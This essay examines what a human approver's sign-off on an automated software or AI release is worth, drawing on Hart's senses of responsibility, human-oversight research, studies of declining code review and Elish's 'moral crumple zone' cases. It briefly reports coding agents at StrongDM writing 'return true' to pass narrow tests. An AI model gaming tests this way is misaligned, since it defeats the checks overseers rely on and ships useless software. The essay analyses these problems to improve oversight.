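# Accountability of human approvers and the moral crumple zone in automated releases

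## How a person comes to approve an automated release

A release puts a new version of software or an AI model into use. Companies make releases through pipelines, which are sequences of mostly automated steps that build the version, test it and send it to users. Many pipelines pause before the last step until a person, called the approver, consents. If the pipeline records that consent under one identifiable person's name, the approver has given a named sign-off.

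The accountability of human approvers concerns what their consent is worth and who should answer for the harm an approved release does. Automation makes these questions harder because an approver may have had no real chance to understand the release. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Whether approvers are in that position, and what to do if they are, is a question for engineers and lawyers as much as for moral philosophers.

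### One release, step by step

Suppose an online pharmacy wants to email its customers when a repeat prescription runs low. An engineer describes the feature in a few sentences and an AI coding system writes it, perhaps 600 lines across a dozen files. The pipeline builds the change by assembling the new code and everything it depends on into a version that can run. Automated tests then give the program inputs and compare the results with answers written beforehand, often by the same AI system. One test creates a customer with a single prescription, moves the clock forward 25 days and checks that an email goes out.

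The next stage is evaluation, which scores qualities that a pass-or-fail test captures badly, such as speed or resistance to attack. This stage takes the most work for a new AI model, because engineers run the model through large sets of questions and tasks and compare its scores with the previous version's. An AI system may also read the code. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged into the main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

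The pipeline then tries the new version on a few users, say one in a hundred for an hour, while monitoring software counts crashes and complaints. If the counts stay low, the approver receives a request to release the version to everyone. Once she approves, the pipeline releases it.

The approver's screen shows green ticks for the tests, evaluation scores beside last week's, a flat graph from the trial, a short summary that the AI system wrote, and a button to approve the release. She can usually open the code, but nothing on the screen gives her much reason to.

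Suppose the code mistakenly sends no email to customers who have two prescriptions. No test covers such customers, so no test fails. An hour's trial cannot reveal that an email due in three weeks will not be sent. The summary describes the feature the engineer asked for, which differs slightly from the feature in the code. The approver also cannot see the earlier failed attempts, or whether the AI system passed by exploiting a weak test.

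This last worry has a precedent at StrongDM, a company that sells access-management software. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes the company's early work with coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision). The agents took shortcuts, such as writing "return true", an instruction that answers yes whatever the input is. This passes a narrowly written test but is useless as software.

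### More code, fewer readers

An approver who distrusts the ticks can read the code or ask a colleague who has read it, but this is becoming harder. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts merged lines that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude, and the company considers it conservative because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity. They are a better guide to how much somebody would have to read, and the company says that human review has become a bottleneck.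 For Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude's share is roughly 90%, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

Anthropic is far from typical. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. That share has probably risen since. But reviews can slow down well before AI writes nearly all the code. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that developers produced 30% more code with AI, while the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. They found no statistically significant increase in finished software.

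Amazon responded to a run of outages in early 2026 by telling junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on every AI-assisted change, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. An internal briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes of the outages, but it is hard to tell from outside how large a part AI played. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* printed a comment from a spokesperson, who mentioned only a regular weekly meeting to review operations.

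StrongDM's AI team, three engineers who started in July 2025, works under rules that forbid humans to write or review the code. Willison (2026), a software developer who saw a demonstration, described a setup in which no human even looks at what the agents produce. According to StrongDM's website, people define what the software should do, the situations it must handle and the constraints that matter, and the agents do the rest.

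The team replaces review with what McCarthy calls scenarios, end-to-end descriptions of how a customer would use the product. The team often stores them outside the codebase, where the agents cannot rewrite them to suit the code. The agents' software runs through these scenarios thousands of times an hour, using working replicas of outside services such as Slack and Google Drive. A language model helps judge the results, and the team computes a "satisfaction" score, which is the fraction of observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user.

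This is a more serious substitute for review than a row of ticks, and it answers the "return true" problem directly. Its weakness is that similar technology writes the code and checks it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that a builder and an inspector with the same blind spots can miss the same fault, however many scenarios they run. McCarthy gives no defect rates that would show how often this happens. The Stanford essay concedes that agent-written code may turn out better than human code, but asks who is liable when a product that guards other companies' systems fails and no person ever looked at the faulty module. It could be the engineers who designed the factory, the AI company whose model wrote the code, or the firm that sold the product. The essay finds no settled answer in existing law.

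An approver's signature puts a name on the release, which seems to show who is accountable for it. It is much less clear what signing commits the approver to.

### What one signature does

A person who signs a release can authorise it, attest that somebody checked something, and accept the blame if it fails. With a single click, they may be doing only one of these.

The power to authorise a release comes from a person's position. An approver's click moves the release forward, but the same click from an engineer without approval rights does nothing. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) discusses a similar example from Joel Feinberg, in which a justice of the peace can marry people and a police chief cannot. A rule gives that power only to the justice, regardless of skill. So an approver who has read nothing about a release authorises it just as fully as one who spent the morning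 reviewing it.

An attestation is a factual claim, so it can be false. If the text beside the pharmacy's button reads "I have reviewed this change", an approver who looked only at the summary has made a false claim, although her authorisation stands. Whether she can attest truthfully depends on the wording. She can quickly confirm that the required tests passed, but perhaps nobody at the company knows enough to say that the release is safe for patients. Many buttons are labelled only "Approve", so people can later dispute what she claimed.

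Accepting blame for a release means promising to answer for it if it goes wrong. A head of department can make that promise for releases she neither authorised nor checked, and people often admire her for it. But the promise does not show that she deserves the blame.

Confusion arises when the company wanted a person to authorise the release, but an auditor treats the approval record as proof that the person checked it, and an angry customer treats the record as an admission of fault.

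### Four senses of "responsible"

The senses of the word "responsible" also need to be separated. In the 1960s the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers (role-responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, that is, sane (capacity-responsibility). The courts held him responsible for the deaths (liability-responsibility).

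Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The pharmacy's approver has a duty to stop bad releases, and she has it before any harm occurs and even if none ever does. Hart doubted that every duty counts as a responsibility. A soldier whose officer orders him to pick up one piece of litter has a duty, but it would be odd to call the litter his responsibility. Hart's best guess was that responsibilities are fairly complex duties that call for care over a period of time. If so, an approver whose job amounts to clicking a button when the ticks are green may not have a responsibility in Hart's sense, because her task is more like picking up the litter than captaining a ship.

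*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems and adds tests for whether a role is fair to assign. Among other things, the person must be able to carry out the role with the support available, and it must not conflict with her other duties. A company that tells its approver to catch dangerous releases but never to delay one has given her a role that fails the second of these tests.

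Causal responsibility concerns only what brought about an outcome, so it extends to things as well as people. Hart's captain, for example, blamed the winter storms. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. By that definition, the approver's click, the coding system's error, the gap in the tests and the decision to run the trial for just an hour all helped to cause the pharmacy's missing emails. The approver's role does not determine how much her action contributed. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) therefore distinguishes a person's role, which gives her duties, from her causal responsibility, which depends on her having had some control over the system and the outcome.

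Liability-responsibility means being open to legal or moral sanction. A patient who missed her medicine might win compensation from the pharmacy while the approver pays nothing, since the law can hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from this category. The coding system can be a cause of the failure and can have tasks, but it cannot owe anyone a duty or suffer a penalty for breaching one, so liability must fall on people or institutions, or on nobody.

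Capacity-responsibility is about the kind of agent a person is. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) describes Hart's account of it as having two parts, the ability to grasp the considerations that bear on one's action and the ability to direct one's own behaviour. Any ordinary adult approver has both, but that does not show that she understood the particular release she approved. Even an excellent engineer with sound judgement may be looking at a screen that omits the one fact she needs.

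### Responsibility, accountability and blame

People often use these words interchangeably after a failure, which harms approvers. In its basic form, moral responsibility means being the author of an outcome. Porter and colleagues hold that an outcome is attributable to someone who helped to cause it if she meets two further conditions. The control condition requires that she could have affected the outcome, which in their version means she had a practical choice not to be a cause of it. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or could reasonably have known, what she was bringing about. The pharmacy's approver could have declined the release, but it is much less certain that she could reasonably have known about the customers with two prescriptions.

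Organisations mostly use "accountability" to mean the duty to explain oneself to somebody entitled to ask. When the pharmacy's managers ask the approver why she let the release through, they are holding her to account but not yet blaming her. Gardner thinks this answering is the core of responsibility, and he agrees with the philosopher J. R. Lucas that traditional accounts are "too blame-centred". On Gardner's view, a rational agent can answer with a justification or an excuse. The approver could justify her decision by saying that the evidence favoured release and that delay would have left every customer without reminders. Or she could offer an excuse, conceding that approval was the wrong decision but explaining why she had good reason to be confused when she made it. Porter and colleagues use "accountability" in a harsher sense, to mean deserving the resentment or punishment that follows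 a moral failure, which is closer to what most people mean by blame.

An approver deserves blame in this sense only if she failed in a duty or in the care that others could reasonably expect of her. If she saw a warning about missing emails and approved the release anyway because it was nearly five o'clock, she probably deserves some blame. If she checked everything the company gave her the means to check, she may owe the managers a full account and the patients an apology without deserving blame.

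### Forty releases a day

A hypothetical approver works an eight-hour day and receives 40 releases in it, which leaves 12 minutes for each if she takes no breaks and does nothing else. If 2% of these releases would do harm once approved, she receives an average of 0.8 harmful releases a day, or 200 in a year of 250 working days. These numbers are invented, and the 2% in particular is an assumption rather than a measurement from any company. The request to release the pharmacy's reminder emails could be any one of her 40, and it arrives with the same green ticks as the rest.

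## When an approver can meaningfully assess a release

An approver can meaningfully assess a release when she can understand the relevant risks, has time to look for them and can stop the release. All three conditions must hold for each release she reviews. The pharmacy's approver may be able to assess a change to a reminder email's wording, but not the 600 lines of code that decide who receives the email.

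A meaningful assessment can still reach the wrong answer, because the definition concerns what the approver is in a position to do. If she reads the code carefully but overlooks the customers with two prescriptions, she has still assessed the release. She has not assessed a release that she approves without looking at it, even if it turns out to be harmless. She doesn't have to understand every line, but she does need to know what harm the release could plausibly do to patients and how she would recognise it.

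### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that must hold before a person can reliably reduce the risks of an automated system.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An approver has it if her rejection stops a release, but not if the reject button is broken or nobody acts on her rejections. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective choices "pseudo-options". An approver who could hold up every release on a Friday evening has causal power, even if using it would make her very unpopular with her colleagues.

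The approver also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about her situation to act well in it. For a release, she needs to know roughly what the new version does, what could go wrong and what would happen if she refused.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. A drunk or exhausted overseer may lack it, and so may a healthy one whose job is badly designed. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in which so little happens that no normal person could stay focused.

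An approver's intentions must also fit the role. She has to want to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. If her bonus depends on the number of releases, she might meet the other three conditions and still let a bad release through.

Causal power and epistemic access closely resemble the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that one who also has fitting intentions is effective.

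Meaningful assessment overlaps with this account but differs in two ways. It leaves out intentions, because a lazy approver who had the time, knowledge and power to check a release still had a real opportunity to assess it. It also makes time a separate requirement, whereas Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that undermine knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough, so a company can't determine from their conditions alone whether 12 minutes is sufficient. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, even if an approver met all four conditions on paper, someone would still have to measure which problems she catches.

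### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked when people control a system that nobody is steering at that moment. They were thinking mainly of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and they proposed two conditions.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to check this is to change the facts and see whether the system's behaviour changes. The pharmacy has a strong reason to avoid leaving patients without medicine, but its pipeline shows the same green ticks whether or not customers with two prescriptions get their email, so it fails to track that reason in this case.

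Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. A named sign-off can fail to meet this condition, even though anybody can follow the record from the missing emails to the approver. The approver knows that people will hold her responsible, but she doesn't understand how the reminder code behaves. The engineer who asked for the feature may understand it better but not realize that anyone would blame him. The company can then connect the release to two people, neither of whom satisfies the condition.

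Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to a person, while the tracking and tracing conditions apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines, so the two can give different results. Suppose an engineer who knows the product well, and accepts responsibility for it, writes a test that blocks any release that skips a customer's reminder. The pipeline now tracks the patients' interests, and the company can trace the outcome to that engineer, even if the approver reads nothing. The pharmacy controls this risk well, but the approver's click adds nothing to that control. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are therefore the better test of what her approval is worth.

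### How the conditions fail in practice

Most obviously, approvers lack time. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 practitioners had up to ten minutes to review each of four self-contained Python files, which averaged 77 lines. At that pace, the pharmacy's 600 lines would take 78 minutes, and an approver could review six such releases in a day instead of 40. Many releases are smaller, and she need not read every line of the large ones. But with 12 minutes per release, she has to rely heavily on what the screen shows her.

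The system under review also produces much of what the approver sees on screen, including the summary and perhaps the tests. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are much less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the request, because the code and the tests may share it. The software developer Randall goes further in *Someone still has to sign it*, arguing that a pass then "validates nothing at all", but such tests can still catch crashes and code that doesn't do what the agent intended.

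A separate AI reviewer may not solve this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of automated reviewers, cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention, and they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Sterz and colleagues describe a related effect, anchoring, in which a judge who sees a high risk score starts to notice the facts that support it. A row of passed checks could plausibly affect an approver in the same way.

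An approver needs expertise in the specific code under review, which even a very good engineer may lack. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites earlier research by Bacchelli and Bird which found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes they reviewed. Dhanorkar and colleagues later found the same difficulty with unfamiliar code from agents, and some of the developers they studied took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. Changes by people who know the code least do not always get the most scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in the open-source projects it examined, AI-assisted changes by contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster than those by core members.

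An approver's refusal may also have no effect, because the pipeline releases the version anyway when a timer runs out or a manager routinely overrules her. Refusing is then a pseudo-option, and people seem to notice when they have no real choice. In the drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash. Even when a refusal would stop the release, it can take too much effort. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after overriding a system may avoid overriding it when they doubt they can explain their decision. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a page of justification, an approver with a vague but correct suspicion will probably approve.

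Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, can undermine both an approver's knowledge and her self-control. It is especially likely when the system is usually right, because she then has good reason to focus on other things. A long enough period without problems may lead to what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

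Randall concludes from this that improving the coding system can make the reviewer worse. A reviewer who finds a fault in one change out of 20 has a reason to keep looking, but one who finds a fault in only one out of 500 learns to expect none. Randall bases this on older research on automation, not on measurements of code reviewers. The pharmacy's approver has to stay attentive for eight hours, but he cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* for the claim that even a motivated person can attentively watch a mostly quiet process for only about half an hour.

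### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a public policy scholar, thinks bad working conditions are only part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. He argued that such policies depend on abilities people mostly lack, and that they can make a faulty system look acceptable by adding a human overseer. People accept wrong outputs in some settings and override accurate ones in others. Remedies such as training, or telling people how confident the system is, have helped inconsistently. Green therefore wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so, which is relevant to any law requiring human oversight, including the EU's AI Act.

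Sterz and colleagues accept much of this but consider the record mixed. They point to cases in which human operators caught automated errors, and to evidence that practising on deliberate errors makes people better at spotting real ones. Software also differs from Green's government algorithms in that a developer who doubts a program can run it with, for example, a customer who has two prescriptions and see what happens. A judge who doubts a prediction that a defendant will reoffend cannot check it this way, because the outcome lies in the future. The developer still needs time to run the test and has to think of the right customer.

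Green's argument therefore doesn't settle the matter for software, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, which should have some evidence that the approver it relies on catches problems.

### How closely people review AI-written code

The available studies mostly concern pull requests, which are proposed changes that a developer submits for review before they are merged into the codebase. A release approver usually sees less of the code than these reviewers do, so the results may well overstate her ability to assess a release.

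In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests in a panel of 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

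The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a reviewer wrote something fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with silent approvals, which carry no comment, stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the study, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals by the end. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so these numbers are an imperfect guide to attention. Still, nearly all the extra reviewing seems to have been silent approvals, which leave the least evidence of attention.

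Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared the first quarter of 2024 with recent quarters across 224 organisations. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. Human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their 2024 rate on pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. This is roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over much more code. The fall on apparently human-written changes suggests that reviewers are short of attention for all changes, although some of the apparently human-written ones probably contain undetected AI-written code.

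Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written output without understanding it is "meaningless". That is a fair judgement of the approval as an assessment, but the approval still authorises the release exactly as well as before, which is part of the danger.

Reviewers may also approve more and comment less as they get used to AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of the reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later part. The tenth of reviews done with the most experience averaged 22% fewer comments than the tenth done with the least. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not simply become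 more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they admit that the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work would be sensible. The fall in comments is weaker evidence against improvement than they suggest, because reviewers would also comment less if the work had fewer faults.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. But people reviewed AI-written and human-written changes in the same repositories at similar rates, about 30% and 31% by the paper's counts. Their comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on the AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on the human-written changes.

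Some evidence also suggests that reviewers take extra care with code they believe is AI-generated. Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code in their experiment but labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled passages and scanned them just as thoroughly. The experimenters planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of them participants found. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, though this evidence is self-reported. Even at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests after June 2025 drew about 9% more human comments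 than comparable changes by the same authors.

These findings are compatible with the decline in review. People often examine the AI-written code they review closely, but it arrives faster than they can review it. An approver with 40 releases a day doesn't have time to examine each one closely, even if she distrusts them all.

### What a 12-minute review is worth

Suppose the approver's 12-minute review catches 10% of harmful releases (an invented figure, like the others in this example). She then stops 20 of the year's 200 harmful releases, and the other 180 go out under her name.

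If she never rejects a harmless release, she approves 9,980 releases in the year, and 1.8% of them do harm, compared with 2% without her. She spends 2,000 hours a year on reviews, or 100 hours for each harmful release she stops. Stopping 20 harmful releases might well justify her salary, particularly at a pharmacy, but a customer can infer very little about a release's safety from her name on it.

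The approver finds something wrong in one release out of 500, or about once every two and a half weeks, which is the rate at which Randall expects a reviewer to stop looking. She misses nine harmful releases for each one she catches, but because 98.2% of her approvals do no harm, she and her manager may both think she is doing well. A much better reviewer, who caught half of the harmful releases, would still approve 100 of them a year.

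### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

A serious objection is that the software hasn't obviously got worse. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes that turned out to be mistakes, fell slightly while human review declined. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to open a new feature in the same repository as to open a bug fix. If reviewers had begun to let through far more faults, this should probably have shown up in both measures. Perhaps experienced reviewers can tell quickly which changes need their attention, and the automated reviewers deal adequately with the rest.

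He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They also warn that the measures don't capture defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The pharmacy's missing emails could easily go uncounted, because nobody would notice them for weeks and an engineer would then probably write a correction instead of reverting the whole feature. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times with heavy AI use, which looks reassuring only because pull requests rose 1.8 times.

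Flat revert rates also don't show that human review keeps faults out. The coding tools may have improved, or the automated reviewers may have caught more. People may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. If so, less careful review did little harm to the software, but an approver's signature offers little protection against those faults.

Revert rates may be too imprecise to measure one approver's performance. Suppose the pharmacy eventually reverts half of the harmful releases that go out. It makes 90 reverts a year with the approver who catches 10% of harmful releases, and would make 100 if she approved everything unread. Chance alone could easily change the total by ten from one year to the next, so the pharmacy could not tell from its reverts whether she was reading anything.

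## The moral crumple zone: definition, cases and limits

The approver who catches 10% of harmful releases still signs off on the other 180 each year. When one of them hurts a patient, her name is the easiest to find, even though other people wrote the tests, designed her screen and decided that she should get 40 releases a day. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) developed the concept for cases like this.

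### Elish's definition

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Elish argued that the human in a complex automated system can absorb blame in the same way. She used "moral crumple zone" to describe how people misattribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system's behaviour.

A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas Elish's moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while the operator closest to it takes the blame. This difference is central to her argument. If everyone agrees that the pilot crashed the plane, people have little reason to doubt the autopilot or to stop buying it.

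Elish thinks a moral crumple zone can arise by accident, through the way a system divides up the work and the way journalists cover a disaster. In aviation, for example, a US federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and the rule has stayed the same for decades while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. Elish accepts that automation has made air travel much safer, but she objects that pilots kept the responsibility after giving up much of the control.

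### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off water needed to carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and backup pumps started. But a pressure relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Some of the backup pipes carried no water because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

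The control-room operators could tell from the alarms that the plant was malfunctioning, but not how. No indicator showed them the closed valves. They also couldn't read the cooling water level directly, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had plenty of causal power but very little epistemic access.

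Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily" on human error. An Associated Press story about the nuclear regulator's report mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed. Elish also points to the plant's managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and whose instructions for testing the valves cut corners to save money. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recognised these systemic problems but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

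### Air France 447

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 flew into ice crystals on its way from Rio de Janeiro to France, and the ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without a speed reading, so it disconnected, and the plane switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented a stall. A plane stalls when it flies too slowly and its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and a stall warning sounded. He kept pulling up, although pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down.

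Elish accepts that the pilots, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, should have had enough knowledge and time to recover at this stage. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where a pilot mainly monitors the systems. The controls let only one pilot steer at a time and gave neither any physical sense of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Eventually the angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

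The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the pilots got from the aircraft, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. A CNN story explained only in its second half that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Elish also attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard, and regulators do not certify how pilot and autopilot work together, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

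### The Uber crash and the prosecution of its driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elish had only a preliminary report, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, later published a full account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

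The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second, because the engineers wanted to avoid hard stops for false alarms. After that it still didn't brake hard, because they had programmed it to do so only when braking could prevent a crash, not just soften one. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars, which left Vasquez as the only other safeguard.

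Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. Vasquez was looking down until about one second before impact. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards the spot where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, though by regulation it does not assign fault. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of precautions against inattention among the contributing factors. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one.

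Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, and that an accident was only a matter of time once Uber had left her alone in the car. The same article quotes the prosecutor telling the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors declined to charge the company.

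A smaller example in Elish's article is closer to the approver's position. In 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers "sign off" on each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal. The car would find the gap and steer into it, so the click would add little to the manoeuvre, but it would mean that the driver had approved it.

### Why nobody blamed the Therac-25 technicians

Elish doesn't think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone, and gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computerised radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain faulty series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. Although the technicians were the nearest operators, the lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and a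 1986 New York Times headline attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake".

Elish explains the difference partly by timing. She expects moral crumple zones to form just after a highly publicised accident, when journalists need an explanation and investigators don't have one yet. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that overconfidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators had led people to discount the incidents. The machine therefore kept its reputation for some time without anybody having to blame a technician.

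The technicians also had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain. At Three Mile Island the operators at least knew that something was wrong, and on Flight 447 the pilots had enough information to respond. An operator who visibly struggles with a failing machine is probably easier to blame than one who never suspected a problem.

Elish also contrasts the Therac-25, which failed to do what its designers intended, with the systems in the other two accidents, which performed as designed. This is a generous description of Three Mile Island, where a valve jammed, but the contrast still matters because when designers make a person the last safeguard, any failure the machine doesn't handle is also a failure by that person. Uber's car did not brake, as its engineers had programmed, and everything after that counted as the driver's mistake.

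The pharmacy's missing emails resemble the Therac-25 overdoses in that the harm emerges over weeks and the approver sees no sign of it. This delay ought to give the managers time to trace the fault to the code and the tests, but a manager in a hurry may stop investigating on finding the approver's signed record that the release could go ahead.

### Scapegoats, sponges, gaps and outsourcing

People can make a scapegoat of anybody, even someone unconnected with the accident, and often choose one after the event. Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is more than this, because the structure of the system directs blame towards the operator. The pharmacy may therefore create one when it designs its approval step, before anything goes wrong. The operator has also usually done something, such as switching off a pump, that makes the blame persuasive.

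Elish mentions in passing that human operators tend to become "liability sponges". The phrase is useful for anyone who bears liability, fairly or not. A director with full authority over a product and a salary that matches the risk might be a liability sponge and have no cause for complaint. A person is a moral crumple zone only if they lack the control that would justify the liability.

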